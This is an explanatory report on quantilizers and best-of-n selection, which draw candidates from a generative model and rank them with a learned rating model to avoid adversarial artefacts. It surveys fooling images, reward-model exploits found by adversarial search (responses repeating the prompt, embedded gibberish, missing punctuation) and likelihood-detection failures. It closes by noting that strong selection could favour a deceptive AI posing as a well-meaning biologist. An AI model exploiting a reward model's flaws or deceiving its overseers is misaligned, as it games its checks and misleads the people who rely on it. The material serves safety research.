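# Using a generative model as a base distribution to get high-rated outputs without adversarial artefacts

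## What is combined: a generative model, a rating model and a rule for choosing

Some machine-learning systems have to produce things that people will like, in settings where nobody can look at every attempt. For example, a system may have to produce a photograph that people will rate highly, using only a model of their ratings. Engineers train this model on photographs that people have already scored, and it predicts a score for any new picture. Searching for the picture with the highest predicted score tends to lead to an unrealistic image that the model scores highly by mistake.

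An alternative keeps the rating model but takes the candidates from a second model, trained on a large collection of real photographs to produce new pictures that resemble them. The system draws a batch of these pictures, scores each one with the rating model, and picks from those near the top. Any picture it picks is one the second model would occasionally produce without this selection. The same method applies to any output a model can learn to produce, such as an essay, a molecule or a plan of action.

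### The parts and their symbols

A generative model, or generator, is a model that engineers train on examples so that its samples resemble those examples. Since it produces some pictures more often than others, it defines a probability distribution over pictures. The usual symbol is γ, and γ(x) is the probability that a single draw gives the picture x. In its role here γ is the base distribution, meaning the distribution from which candidates come before any selection happens. (A base distribution need not come from a trained generator. Somebody could write one down by hand, or record what people do. For photographs neither is practical.)

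Generators differ in how they make a sample, and three families matter most:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a vector of random numbers into a whole image in one pass. During training a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these images from real ones, and the generator learns to make that harder.
- An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, drawing each piece from a distribution that depends on the pieces before it. In a text the pieces are words or parts of words; in an image they can be pixels, row after row.
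- A diffusion model starts from pure random noise and removes the noise in many small steps. A network that has learned to undo noise added to the training images computes each step.

All of these generators sample at random, so two runs with different random numbers give two different pictures, and neither is likely to be the most probable picture under γ. This training doesn't use ratings, so a generator that fits its examples well will produce dull photographs about as often as they appeared in its training collection.

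The rating model takes a picture x and returns a predicted rating, r̂(x). The true rating, r(x), is the one people would give after examining the picture properly. A portrait that impresses at a glance but shows a hand with six fingers has a low r. Because raters can miss such flaws, the ratings used for training are an imperfect record of r, and the rating model fits that record imperfectly. An adversarial artefact is an unrealistic output, or an unrealistic feature of one, that the rating model scores highly by mistake, so that r̂ is high and r is low.

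The rating model scores pictures but cannot produce them, and the generator produces pictures without taking into account whether people like them.

The rule for choosing takes γ and r̂ and returns one output. The extreme options are to ignore r̂ and return the generator's first sample, or to ignore γ and return whichever possible image has the highest r̂. This report often refers to two rules between these extremes. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by predicted rating. Setting q = 1 gives back the generator unchanged, so *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by Ryan Carey, describes plain imitation as a special case of quantilization. Best-of-n draws n samples from the generator and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating.

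*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) lists the ingredients of a quantilizer as a base distribution, a quantile and an ordering over outputs. An ordering is enough because the quantilizer, like best-of-n, uses r̂ only to rank the candidates. Doubling every predicted rating, or adding five to all of them, therefore doesn't affect the choice. Similarly, if an artefact outscores every other candidate, the choice doesn't depend on how large the gap is.

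### The procedure

Put together, the method runs like this:

1. Collect examples of the kind of output wanted, and train the generator on them.
2. Collect people's ratings of a set of outputs, and train the rating model to predict them.
3. Draw a batch of N samples from the generator.
4. Compute r̂ for every sample and sort the batch.
5. Choose from the top. With N = 10,000 and q = 0.01, a quantilizer keeps the best 100 and picks one of those by lot. Best-of-n keeps only the first in the list.

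Step 5 only approximates a quantilizer, because a quantilizer samples from the top fraction of γ itself rather than the top of a finite batch. The difference is small when the batch is large. The amount of computation is a more practical concern. A system has to draw 1/q samples on average to get one in the top fraction q, so choosing from the top thousandth means running the generator about a thousand times for each usable picture.

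Steps 3 to 5 change neither model. Other methods build the choice into generation, either by training the generator further on the predicted ratings or by steering each sample towards a higher r̂ as it forms. These methods also start from a generator and a rating model, but use them differently to produce an output.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple example lets us compare rules using exact arithmetic. Suppose the generator produces photographs, and the predicted ratings of its ordinary samples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one ordinary sample in 44 scores above 2, one in 740 above 3, and one in 32,000 above 4. Suppose also that the rating model is roughly right on these samples.

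One sample in a million is an artefact, a picture that the rating model scores at 20 but that people would score as worthless.

The chance that an ordinary sample scores 20 or more is about 3 in 10⁸⁹, so in practice any picture with that score is an artefact. Yet the checks an engineer would normally run are unlikely to reveal it. A test of the rating model on 10,000 fresh samples from the generator would have a 99% chance of including no artefacts. The artefact also has little effect on the average error. If people would rate it 10 units below an average photograph, the rating model is wrong by 30, which adds 0.00003 to the average error over a million samples.

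The example gives every artefact the same score, whereas the scores of real artefacts would vary. More importantly, it leaves out realistic photographs that the rating model badly overrates, and real rating models do make such mistakes.

### Goodhart's law

The gap between r̂ and r is an example of the general problem described by Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (as worded in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*). The measure tracked the goal under ordinary conditions, but optimizing it hard leads to unusual conditions, where it may no longer track the goal.

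Here r̂ is the measure and r is the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove, in their own formal setting, that whether optimising the measure does harm depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. When the tail is long, optimising the measure can make the goal worse. The one-in-a-million artefact is a crude version of such a tail, since the error is nearly always small but occasionally enormous. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways in which a metric that was useful for improving a system can fail under further optimisation. For a rating model, over-optimisation means raising the predicted rating past the point where the true rating starts to fall.

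### Where the idea came from

Jessica Taylor worked out the central idea in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. An early version appears in her *Learning a concept using only positive examples* (2015). In its example, a machine that can assemble matter atom by atom is given files describing real burritos and has to make a new one. Taylor suggests fitting a generative model to the files and having the machine build a sample from it.

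If only some burritos are printable, or only some are good enough to want, the machine has to select, and selection can make a very rare burrito likely. Taylor measures this effect in "bits of unnaturalness", the logarithm of the largest factor by which selection makes any burrito more probable. Keeping only burritos that make up one thousandth of the distribution adds about ten bits. This setup has the same basic structure as the photograph problem, except that the generator was imaginary. To learn the distribution, the machine needed a hypercomputer running a variant of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no real computer can carry out.

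The name "quantilizer" comes from Taylor's paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, which MIRI's *New paper* announced in November 2015, before its presentation at a workshop of the 2016 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The paper considers an agent that chooses actions, with a utility function in place of r̂. Its abstract gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would instead pick at random among the top few per cent of actions in γ, which might weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, and Taylor proved a limit on how much more harm it can do, on average, than sampling actions directly from γ.

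Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) brings the earlier work on actions and utilities much closer to the case of photographs and ratings. It treats the utility function as an estimate of an unknown objective, rather than as what the agent ought to want, and assumes only that the estimate's average error over γ is small. Somebody who has r̂ and wants r is in the same position. The assumption also fits the invented example, where the average error is tiny even though one rare picture is wildly misjudged.

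Paul Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, from September 2015, describes a related scheme that adapts the GAN so that a human takes the place of the training data. The human does a task, an AI system tries to produce work that a discriminator cannot distinguish from the human's, and the human does the task in whatever way is easiest to imitate. The scheme has no rating model. Only the human's decisions are aimed at getting a good result, and the AI system just learns to imitate them.

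In 2016 the two halves of the method turned up side by side in a research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch's *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Two of its eight topics matter here. Under "conservative concepts" it asks for classifiers that leave out highly atypical examples and edge cases, so that a system told to make a screwdriver makes a fairly average one. The agenda considers GANs for this purpose and raises a difficulty: on complex tasks a system may be far better at telling objects apart than at making them, in which case its products will never pass for the real thing. (It might, for example, lack the exact shades of paint on the original screwdrivers.)

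"Mild optimization" is the agenda's name for achieving a goal pretty well without searching for the best score. One older proposal was to satisfice, or accept any option that clears a set threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conceded when he suggested it that the first option to clear the threshold may be an extreme one, and Taylor and colleagues make the same point. For example, if a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan it considers could be to make as many as physics allows.

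The photograph example has the same weakness. An artefact rated 20 and a good photograph both pass a threshold of 3, so the system's choice depends heavily on the order in which it considers candidates. A quantilizer determines that order by drawing candidates at random from γ.

Quantilizers therefore depend heavily on γ, and the agenda's main objection to them is that someone has to find a distribution whose top 1% will probably solve the task and whose ordinary draws are still safe. The *Quantilization* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, was last edited in December 2024 and still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems fair for an agent acting in the open world. The problem is easier for photographs, because a trained generator is a γ that an engineer can sample from as often as available computing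 power allows.

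## Why maximising a predicted rating gives unrealistic outputs

The invented example assumed that artefacts exist. Real rating models have them because training brings their predictions close to people's ratings only for the pictures in the training set, which are a tiny fraction of those a search can reach. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has about 473,000 digits. Nearly all of these images look like television static, and a collection of rated photographs would probably contain no static.

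The rating model still returns a number for static, but nothing in its training kept that number close to the rating people would give, so it could be far too low or far too high. These errors do no harm while the model only scores photographs, but a search for the highest r̂ over all images selects the ones that the model overrates.

### How a search selects upward errors

The predicted rating is r̂ = r + e, where r is the true rating and e is the rating model's error. If two photographs both have a true rating of 6, and each has an error of +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other, the errors average zero. But if we pick a photograph with the highest predicted rating, its error is +1 in three of the four equally likely cases, and −1 only when both errors are −1. Its average error is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = +0.5. With ten such photographs, the chance that all the errors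 are −1 is one in 1,024, and the average error of the one we pick is about +0.998.

So far the choice does no harm, since the photographs are equally good. Suppose we now add ten images of static, each with a true rating of 1. The model's training set contained no static, so we assume its errors there are larger, +8 or −8 with equal chance, though they still average zero. No photograph can score above 7, but an image of static with an upward error scores 9, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1,023 in 1,024. The search will almost always return static, even though the model rates static five points below the photographs on average.

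A short argument shows that this doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Let b be the picture with the highest true rating and w the picture with the highest predicted rating. Since w has the highest predicted rating, r(w) + e(w) ≥ r(b) + e(b), which rearranges to

e(w) ≥ e(b) + (r(b) − r(w)).

The last bracket is never negative, because b is the best picture. If the error on b averages zero, then the winner's error averages at least as much as the true rating lost by choosing w instead of b. (The same holds for a search among realistic pictures, where errors are usually smaller but don't vanish.)

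In practice, a rating model's errors on similar images are correlated, because a neural network's output changes fairly smoothly with its input. A search can therefore find overrated images without relying on luck. It can compute the gradient, which is the direction of change in the pixels that raises r̂ fastest, change the image slightly in that direction, and repeat. Taylor and colleagues quote a related warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values. If a rating model never saw a badly distorted photograph, its ratings may not limit how distorted the image becomes.

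### Fooling images

The classic evidence comes from image classifiers, where the model's confidence that a picture belongs to a category corresponds to r̂. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. They searched for high-confidence images with an evolutionary algorithm that stored the best image so far for each category. The algorithm repeatedly made random changes to one of the stored images and saved the result in every category where it received higher confidence than the current image.

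They tried two ways of building the images. In the first, every pixel started as random noise and changed independently. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across the categories was only 21.59%, although the search reached 99% or more in 45 of them. In the second, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give symmetrical and repeating patterns. This reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs. Most of the images were unrecognisable to anyone who hadn't seen the label.

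The images did contain some features of their categories. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Many images repeated one such feature over and over, and when the researchers deleted some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly.

The pattern-making network could draw recognisable objects, so an inability to draw them doesn't explain why maximising AlexNet's confidence produced unrecognisable images. The paper compares these images with ones from Picbreeder, a website where visitors used the same kind of network and bred recognisable objects by choosing the images they liked as parents for the next generation. AlexNet's first label for the Picbreeder objects often fitted the name the visitor had given.

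Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on the raw pixels, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, and reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. The method is a form of activation maximisation, a search for an input that makes one of a network's units respond as strongly as possible. The same failure can occur with sound. *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (Mishra, Stoller and colleagues, 2019) applied activation maximisation to a network that detects singing, and used a GAN to keep the sounds realistic. Even so, the worst of its 27 settings produced spectrograms (charts of a sound's energy by pitch and time) with peaks about ten times as high as in real music.

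AlexNet is very old for this field, so we can't infer much about current models from its exact percentages, but the explanation that Nguyen and colleagues favour would apply to newer classifiers too.

### What a classifier leaves out

They point out that a classifier learns boundaries between categories, and that the region it assigns to a category can be far larger than the region its training examples occupy. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "dog" region but far from any photograph of a dog.

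This can happen even when the classifier is perfect. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common, and write p(x|dog) for the probability that a random dog photograph is exactly the image x. The correct confidence that x shows a dog is

p(x|dog) / (p(x|dog) + p(x|cat)).

If a piece of static x has p(x|dog) = 10⁻³⁰⁰ and p(x|cat) = 10⁻³⁰⁴, the correct confidence that it shows a dog is 99.99%, even though such an image would practically never turn up in either category. Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves the confidence unchanged, so it doesn't reflect how common x is among real pictures, which is the information needed to make a realistic dog.

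A rating model has one advantage. People would give static a low rating, so a perfect rating model would too, although its top-scoring picture might still not look ordinary. But an actual rating model can only learn to rate static low from examples, and useful examples are hard to get.

Taylor and colleagues give the example of engineers who train a classifier on detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then have a machine build whatever the classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver. The machine might build an extremely tiny screwdriver that is cheap to make but useless. A classifier works well only if its negative training examples represent the ones it will meet in use. When a machine builds objects to maximise the classifier's score, the negatives that matter are odd borderline objects like the tiny screwdriver, and a collection of 10,000 ordinary objects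 will include few of these. Making the category as narrow as possible doesn't work either, because then only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers belong to it and the machine can't make a new one.

The agenda also retells an old parable about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. In its training pictures, all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloudy skies, and the network had learned to measure brightness. It did very well on pictures like those, but a search for the most "Soviet" picture could have returned a plain white rectangle.

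### The same failure in text

Language model developers make heavy use of rating models, usually called reward models, to score responses to a prompt. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of searching for bad responses that reward models score highly.

Their search trains a language model by trial and error to write such responses, using scores from two rating models: R₁ from the target and R₂ from a second model. If a response's R₁ is above a threshold, the average R₁ of ordinary responses to the same prompt, its reward is R₁ − λR₂, where λ is a weight larger than 1. Any other response always gets a lower reward. The best strategy is therefore to write text that the target rates above average and the second model rates very low. In a simulated version of the experiment, the success rate fell from 93% to 16% when the two models had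 equal weight, and to zero without the threshold.

The search targeted three publicly available reward models near the top of a standard ranking and found a different weakness in each. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to answers without punctuation.

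An attack succeeded if the target rated the adversarial response above a second response but the judge preferred the second. With human judges, the success rates were 100%, 83% and 79% respectively, from about 50 examples for each model. Automated judging was less consistent. On the second target, a large language model acting as judge confirmed only 24% of the attacks, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the bad responses may fool automated judges as well.

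These rates show that a deliberate search can find high-scoring bad responses. They don't show how often ordinary optimisation would produce them, because this search looks specifically for responses on which two models disagree. When the researchers instead trained a language model on the target's score alone, for three times the training time that gave the best results, people confirmed only 18% to 24% of its responses as successful attacks. Many of the others were decent answers with quirks such as excessive formatting.

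Another of their measurements fits the account of errors given above. In the simulated setting, they compared the disagreement between two rating models with the true quality of each response. On ordinary responses the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting quality. On the adversarial responses, which were far from the training examples, it was −0.70, so a large disagreement was a good sign of low quality.

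### Repairing the rating model

If the problem is missing negative examples, an obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means running the search, labelling what it finds as bad, and training the rating model again. Taylor and colleagues doubted in 2016 that this would be enough. It requires people to label many weird examples correctly, which can be hard even for them, and a model trained on many adversarial examples will usually still rate others wrongly.

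Nguyen and colleagues had already tried putting their fooling images into a new category and retraining. This did not help a small classifier of handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the search still found new ones with 99.99% confidence. For the ImageNet classifier, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the category for fooling images. It had learned to recognise the drawing style, which helps against a search that uses the same style but may not help against one that uses another.

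Retraining helped Bukharin and colleagues more. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response marked as better than an adversarial one, and after two rounds their attack stopped working. Language models trained against the retrained rating model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before over-optimisation set in, though in the simulated setting their best performance rose only slightly. The process took three times as much computing as the usual one. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too alike. The method also can't find a response that both rating models overrate. These results are good evidence that retraining delays over-optimisation, but weaker evidence that it prevents it, since the attack that stopped working is the one that supplied the training examples.

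The usual way to make an image classifier robust is to search, at each training step, for the small change to each picture that hurts the classifier's performance most, and then train on the changed picture. Changing a picture to raise such a classifier's score for a category tends to add visible features of that category, whereas with an ordinary classifier the score often rises through changes that people can't see.

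Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate pictures. They started from a random blurry image and raised the classifier's score for a chosen category by gradient steps, keeping the picture within a fixed distance of its starting point. Many of the results look realistic. On the Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary across images, the method scored 259.0 against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading GAN at the time. On the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images as a group with real ones and where lower is better, it scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4.

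Santurkar and colleagues explain the contrast by calling their samples "essentially adversarial examples". Such examples often fool other classifiers too, including the one used to compute the Inception Score, so a classifier's confidence is a poor check on pictures made by maximising another classifier's confidence. Their method also restricts which images it searches. It draws starting images from a crude generative model, a normal distribution fitted to each category's photographs, and the distance limit keeps each result near its starting image.

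Robust training of this kind covers only a small neighbourhood around each real image. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four robust classifiers whose training allowed each colour value to change by at most 4 steps out of 255. They searched the inputs of a GAN to produce 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted. Each classifier matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images optimised against it, while the majority vote of other participants matched them on 85.0% to 86.8%. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because exactly one of the two agrees with each answer, but a classifier that drew its boundaries where people do would have scored around 86%, and none did. Reznik and colleagues also mention a 2020 experiment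 that searched over raw pixels for images on which two robust classifiers disagreed, and often produced unrecognisable ones.

The best recent results come from adding a second kind of training. In *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine a classifier's category scores into one overall score for realism. During training, they alter photographs of subjects outside ImageNet's categories step by step to raise this score. They then train the classifier to score the altered pictures low and real ImageNet photographs high. As the classifier changes, the search produces new pictures for it to reject, which supplies the missing negative examples throughout training.

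The added training greatly improves the FID of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 15.12 with robust training alone to 5.28. A larger and more modern network reaches 3.29, while the best dedicated generator in the comparison reaches 1.73. Classification accuracy falls from 64.9% to 56.0% for ResNet-50 and from 78.3% to 75.8% for the larger network. The new models are also more overconfident on ImageNet. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) likewise reports that a single scoring function trained against negative samples can produce ImageNet pictures at 256 by 256 pixels.

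Even these scores don't show that a search could now run without limit. Yin and colleagues start each picture from a real photograph of something else, and with their best model they take only 36 steps. The training behind the improvement also resembles that of a GAN's discriminator, since it teaches the classifier to tell real photographs from manufactured ones, so the improvement came from making the classifier partly a generative model.

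## What the generative model contributes

A generator is trained to capture how common an image is among real pictures, which doesn't affect a classifier's confidence that the image shows a dog. If the generator can compute γ(x), the probability it assigns to an image x, engineers usually train it by raising the average of log γ(x) over the training examples. The probabilities of all possible images must add up to 1, so this training gradually moves probability from static to photographs.

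Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, report figures that show how strong this concentration is. They trained a generator called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each made up of 3,072 colour values. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the number of bits needed to encode each value using the model. Fewer bits mean a more probable image. A model that made all images equally likely would need 8 bits per value, and Glow needed 3.464 on photographs outside its training set. Such a photograph is therefore about 10⁴²⁰⁰ times as probable under Glow as it would be if all images were equally likely.

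Training a GAN doesn't involve these probabilities, but the discriminator soon learns to recognise static, so the generator learns not to make it.

A batch from a good generator consists almost entirely of realistic images. If the rating model was trained on people's ratings of similar images, it only has to score the kind of input on which its errors are usually small.

### Samples, probabilities and gradients

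Drawing a batch of outputs and choosing from the highest-rated ones requires only samples, so it works with any generator. Other methods also need the probability of a given output or a gradient, which not every generator provides.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. It makes new images by decoding random vectors. A normalizing flow, such as Glow, turns a random vector into an image through a series of reversible steps. In VAEs, flows and GANs, the space of input vectors is called the latent space.

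| Generator | Probability of a given output | Useful gradients | Methods it permits besides sampling and choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Not available | From the image back to the latent vector | Searching the latent space |
| VAE | Lower bound | From the image back to the latent vector | Searching the latent space |
| Normalizing flow | Exact density | From the image back to the latent vector; of log γ(x) | Searching the latent space; penalties based on log γ(x) |
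| Autoregressive (text) | Exact | None with respect to the words, which are discrete | Fine-tuning with a penalty for drifting from γ |
| Diffusion | Exact for a deterministic sampler, bounds or estimates for a random one | Of the noisy image's log density, at each step | Guidance, which adds a gradient favouring some property to each step; fine-tuning with a penalty |

An autoregressive model gives exact probabilities because it computes a probability for each piece as it goes, and the probability of the whole output is their product:

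γ(x) = γ(x₁) · γ(x₂ | x₁) · γ(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A flow can compute an image's likelihood by running the image backwards to its latent vector and correcting for how much the steps stretch or squeeze space. In a VAE, many latent vectors could lead to the same image, and adding up all their contributions takes too much computation, so engineers use a lower bound on the likelihood instead. Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out of their experiments because there was no settled way to evaluate a GAN's likelihoods.

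The way to calculate an image's likelihood under a diffusion model depends on how the system removes the noise. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, explain that a deterministic version allows exact likelihoods but requires extra computation. Earlier work reported only lower bounds for the random version, which tends to give better images. Their estimate for the random version adds no computation, and in two test models it had a correlation above 0.99 with the likelihood from the deterministic version.

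### Why the method samples

An engineer could search for the single most probable output of a generator that can compute probabilities. With text, this output is often very short. Suppose a model of restaurant reviews produces the one-word review "Great!" once in 10,000 samples. If each word of a particular 100-word review has a one-in-five chance, the whole review has a probability of 0.2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰. "Great!" could easily be the most probable review, even though the model almost always produces something else.

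Comparing the average probability per word removes the advantage of short texts, but it favours repetition. After a phrase has occurred several times in a row, a language model often gives a high probability to the same phrase again, so repeating it raises the average.

The same thing happens with continuous outputs. Many GANs take a latent vector z of 512 independent normal random numbers. Its density is proportional to exp(−|z|²/2), which is highest when every number is zero. But there is very little space near zero. The volume of a thin shell at distance L from zero grows as L⁵¹¹, so the probability of drawing a vector of length near L is proportional to

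L⁵¹¹ exp(−L²/2),

which peaks at L = √511, or about 22.6. Nearly all samples have a length between 20 and 25. The density at zero is about 10¹¹¹ times the density at a typical vector, yet the chance of drawing a vector less than half the typical length is below one in 10⁷⁰.

In a GAN trained on faces, the zero vector, which is the densest latent vector, may well give an ordinary, rather average face, so using it can be harmless. But it gives the same face every time, so the rating model can't be used to choose between outputs. It also may not give the densest image, because the generator stretches some parts of latent space more than others.

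Karczewski and colleagues searched for the images with the highest likelihood under diffusion models trained on faces, churches and ImageNet pictures. Their method removes noise randomly, as usual, up to a chosen point, and then deterministically, in a way that leads towards high likelihood. On a CIFAR-10 model, they compared the results with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, none of which had a higher likelihood.

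These very high-likelihood images looked unnatural. Starting the deterministic part while the picture was still mostly noise gave a blank image. Starting from moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and starting from low noise gave blurry pictures. Blurring real photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Images that compressed better had higher likelihood, with a 97% correlation between the model's estimate and the information content measured by file size.

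### Likelihood as a test of realism

Rejecting candidates with a low likelihood γ(x) is an unreliable check on realism, because a model can assign higher likelihood to images unlike its training data. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 photographs. Over an image's 3,072 values, this gap makes the model's density at a typical house-number image more than 10⁹⁹⁰ times its density at a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

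The result also held for a VAE and for PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the pictures of animals and vehicles a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the direction of the effect by the variance of the data. Suppose a model treats one colour value as normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². For data with the same mean and variance s², the average log density is

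−½ log(2πσ²) − s²/(2σ²).

Data with a smaller variance s² get a higher likelihood, even if they come from a different source. The house-number images have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 but vary less. Pulling the pixels of any image towards middle grey also reduces their variance, and doing so raised the likelihood of both datasets.

A search can exploit this when likelihood is part of its objective. Suppose an engineer hopes to keep the search realistic by maximising

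r̂(x) + λ log₂ γ(x),

where λ is the weight on likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues found that images of a single constant value scored best of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Over a whole image, that is 8,832 bits fewer than an average unseen photograph. With λ = 0.001, the constant image gets a bonus of 8.8 rating points over that photograph. A smaller λ shrinks the bonus but also weakens the restraint on noisy artefacts.

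Replacing the penalty with a minimum likelihood doesn't solve the problem. The search could begin with a plain grey image and add whatever faint pattern the rating model overrates. As long as the pattern lowers the log-likelihood by less than 8,832 bits, the result still has a higher likelihood than an average real photograph and meets the minimum.

Sampling from γ avoids these images because there are so few of them. Only 2²⁴ images consist of a single colour. Even if each of them needed just 0.589 bits per dimension, or about 1,809 bits in all, their combined probability would be roughly 2²⁴ × 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁹, or 10⁻⁵³⁷. (The penalty that language model developers commonly use in fine-tuning is also safer than the one above, because it applies to a whole distribution and makes it costly to concentrate on one likely output.)

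### What later work found

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) confirmed the problem in both flows and diffusion models. OOD means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data. In one test, a flow trained on images of clothing assigned notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than to OOD images.

They explain that a region's probability is its density times its volume, so a very dense region can still almost never produce a sample. In their example, three-dimensional data forms two clusters. The main one is like a flat sheet, with width σ in two directions and a tiny thickness ε in the third. The second is like a line, with length σ in one direction and thickness ε in the other two, and has a total probability of δ. If δ is small, the centre of the second cluster is about δσ/ε times as dense as the centre of the first. With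 σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the second centre is a thousand times as dense, but only one sample in a million comes from that cluster.

Simple images resemble the second cluster because they can vary in fewer ways. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimated the number of directions in which the model's output can vary near an image, and accepted the image only if both this number and the likelihood were high. The combined test matched or beat the best existing methods built on the same generators.

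Better training alone may not fix the raw likelihood score. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density depends on how one writes down the data. For example, suppose a number x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, so that 0.9 is nine times as dense as 0.1. If we record y = x² instead, every value of y has the same density. The data haven't changed, but the apparent evidence that 0.1 is unusual has disappeared. (The probabilities of whole texts don't have this problem, because texts are discrete.)

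Experiments support this doubt about better training. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained generators usually detected foreign data better than fully trained ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared flows of different sizes trained on pictures of celebrities. The flows with better likelihoods on these pictures weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10. The paper argues that γ(x) alone cannot show whether x came from elsewhere, because that also depends on how probable x is under the other source.

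This suggests comparing two models and using the ratio of their likelihoods. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) describes several such proposals, which use different second models, and notes that using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that foreign data are uniformly distributed. It is hard to choose a second model that covers the right foreign data. For an optimiser's artefacts, this is much like the earlier problem of finding negative examples for a classifier, because nobody knows in advance what the artefacts will look like.

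Typical samples have likelihoods below the maximum, so another proposal is to reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tested such a rule and found that it failed when Glow was trained on celebrity faces, because the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images overlapped too much with those of real faces for any threshold to separate them reliably.

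The cause is still disputed. *Resultant* (2024) reviews several explanations and concludes that the fundamental reasons are unresolved, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still describes likelihood as an unreliable indicator. Using a quantilizer or best-of-n doesn't require knowing the cause, because neither uses the value of γ(x).

### What to train the generator on

The training data determine which outputs are ordinary for the model. Suppose one phone snapshot in 1,000 is good enough for a magazine, compared with one in 20 pictures by professional photographers. A generator that reproduces the professionals' distribution needs about 20 samples for each usable picture instead of 1,000, and this weaker selection favours rare artefacts less. However, the professional collection is probably smaller and may contain few pictures of some subjects.

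Choosing a base distribution is harder for an agent that selects actions or plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* takes up Taylor's proposal to train a generative model on human actions, since nobody knows how to write down a safe distribution explicitly. In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues raised a doubt about imitating people on complex tasks such as designing a new jet engine. The system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than the engineering itself.

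Jermyn suggests prompting a large language model trained on human writing with an introduction to a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The model would then continue with that person's description of how to do it. This is easy to set up, but a bad person who believes they are good would fit the prompt just as well. Asking for someone "extremely capable" gives more useful plans but also raises the chance of serious harm, for example from a biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier. Strong selection may even favour text in the voice of a deceptive AI posing as a capable and well-meaning biologist.

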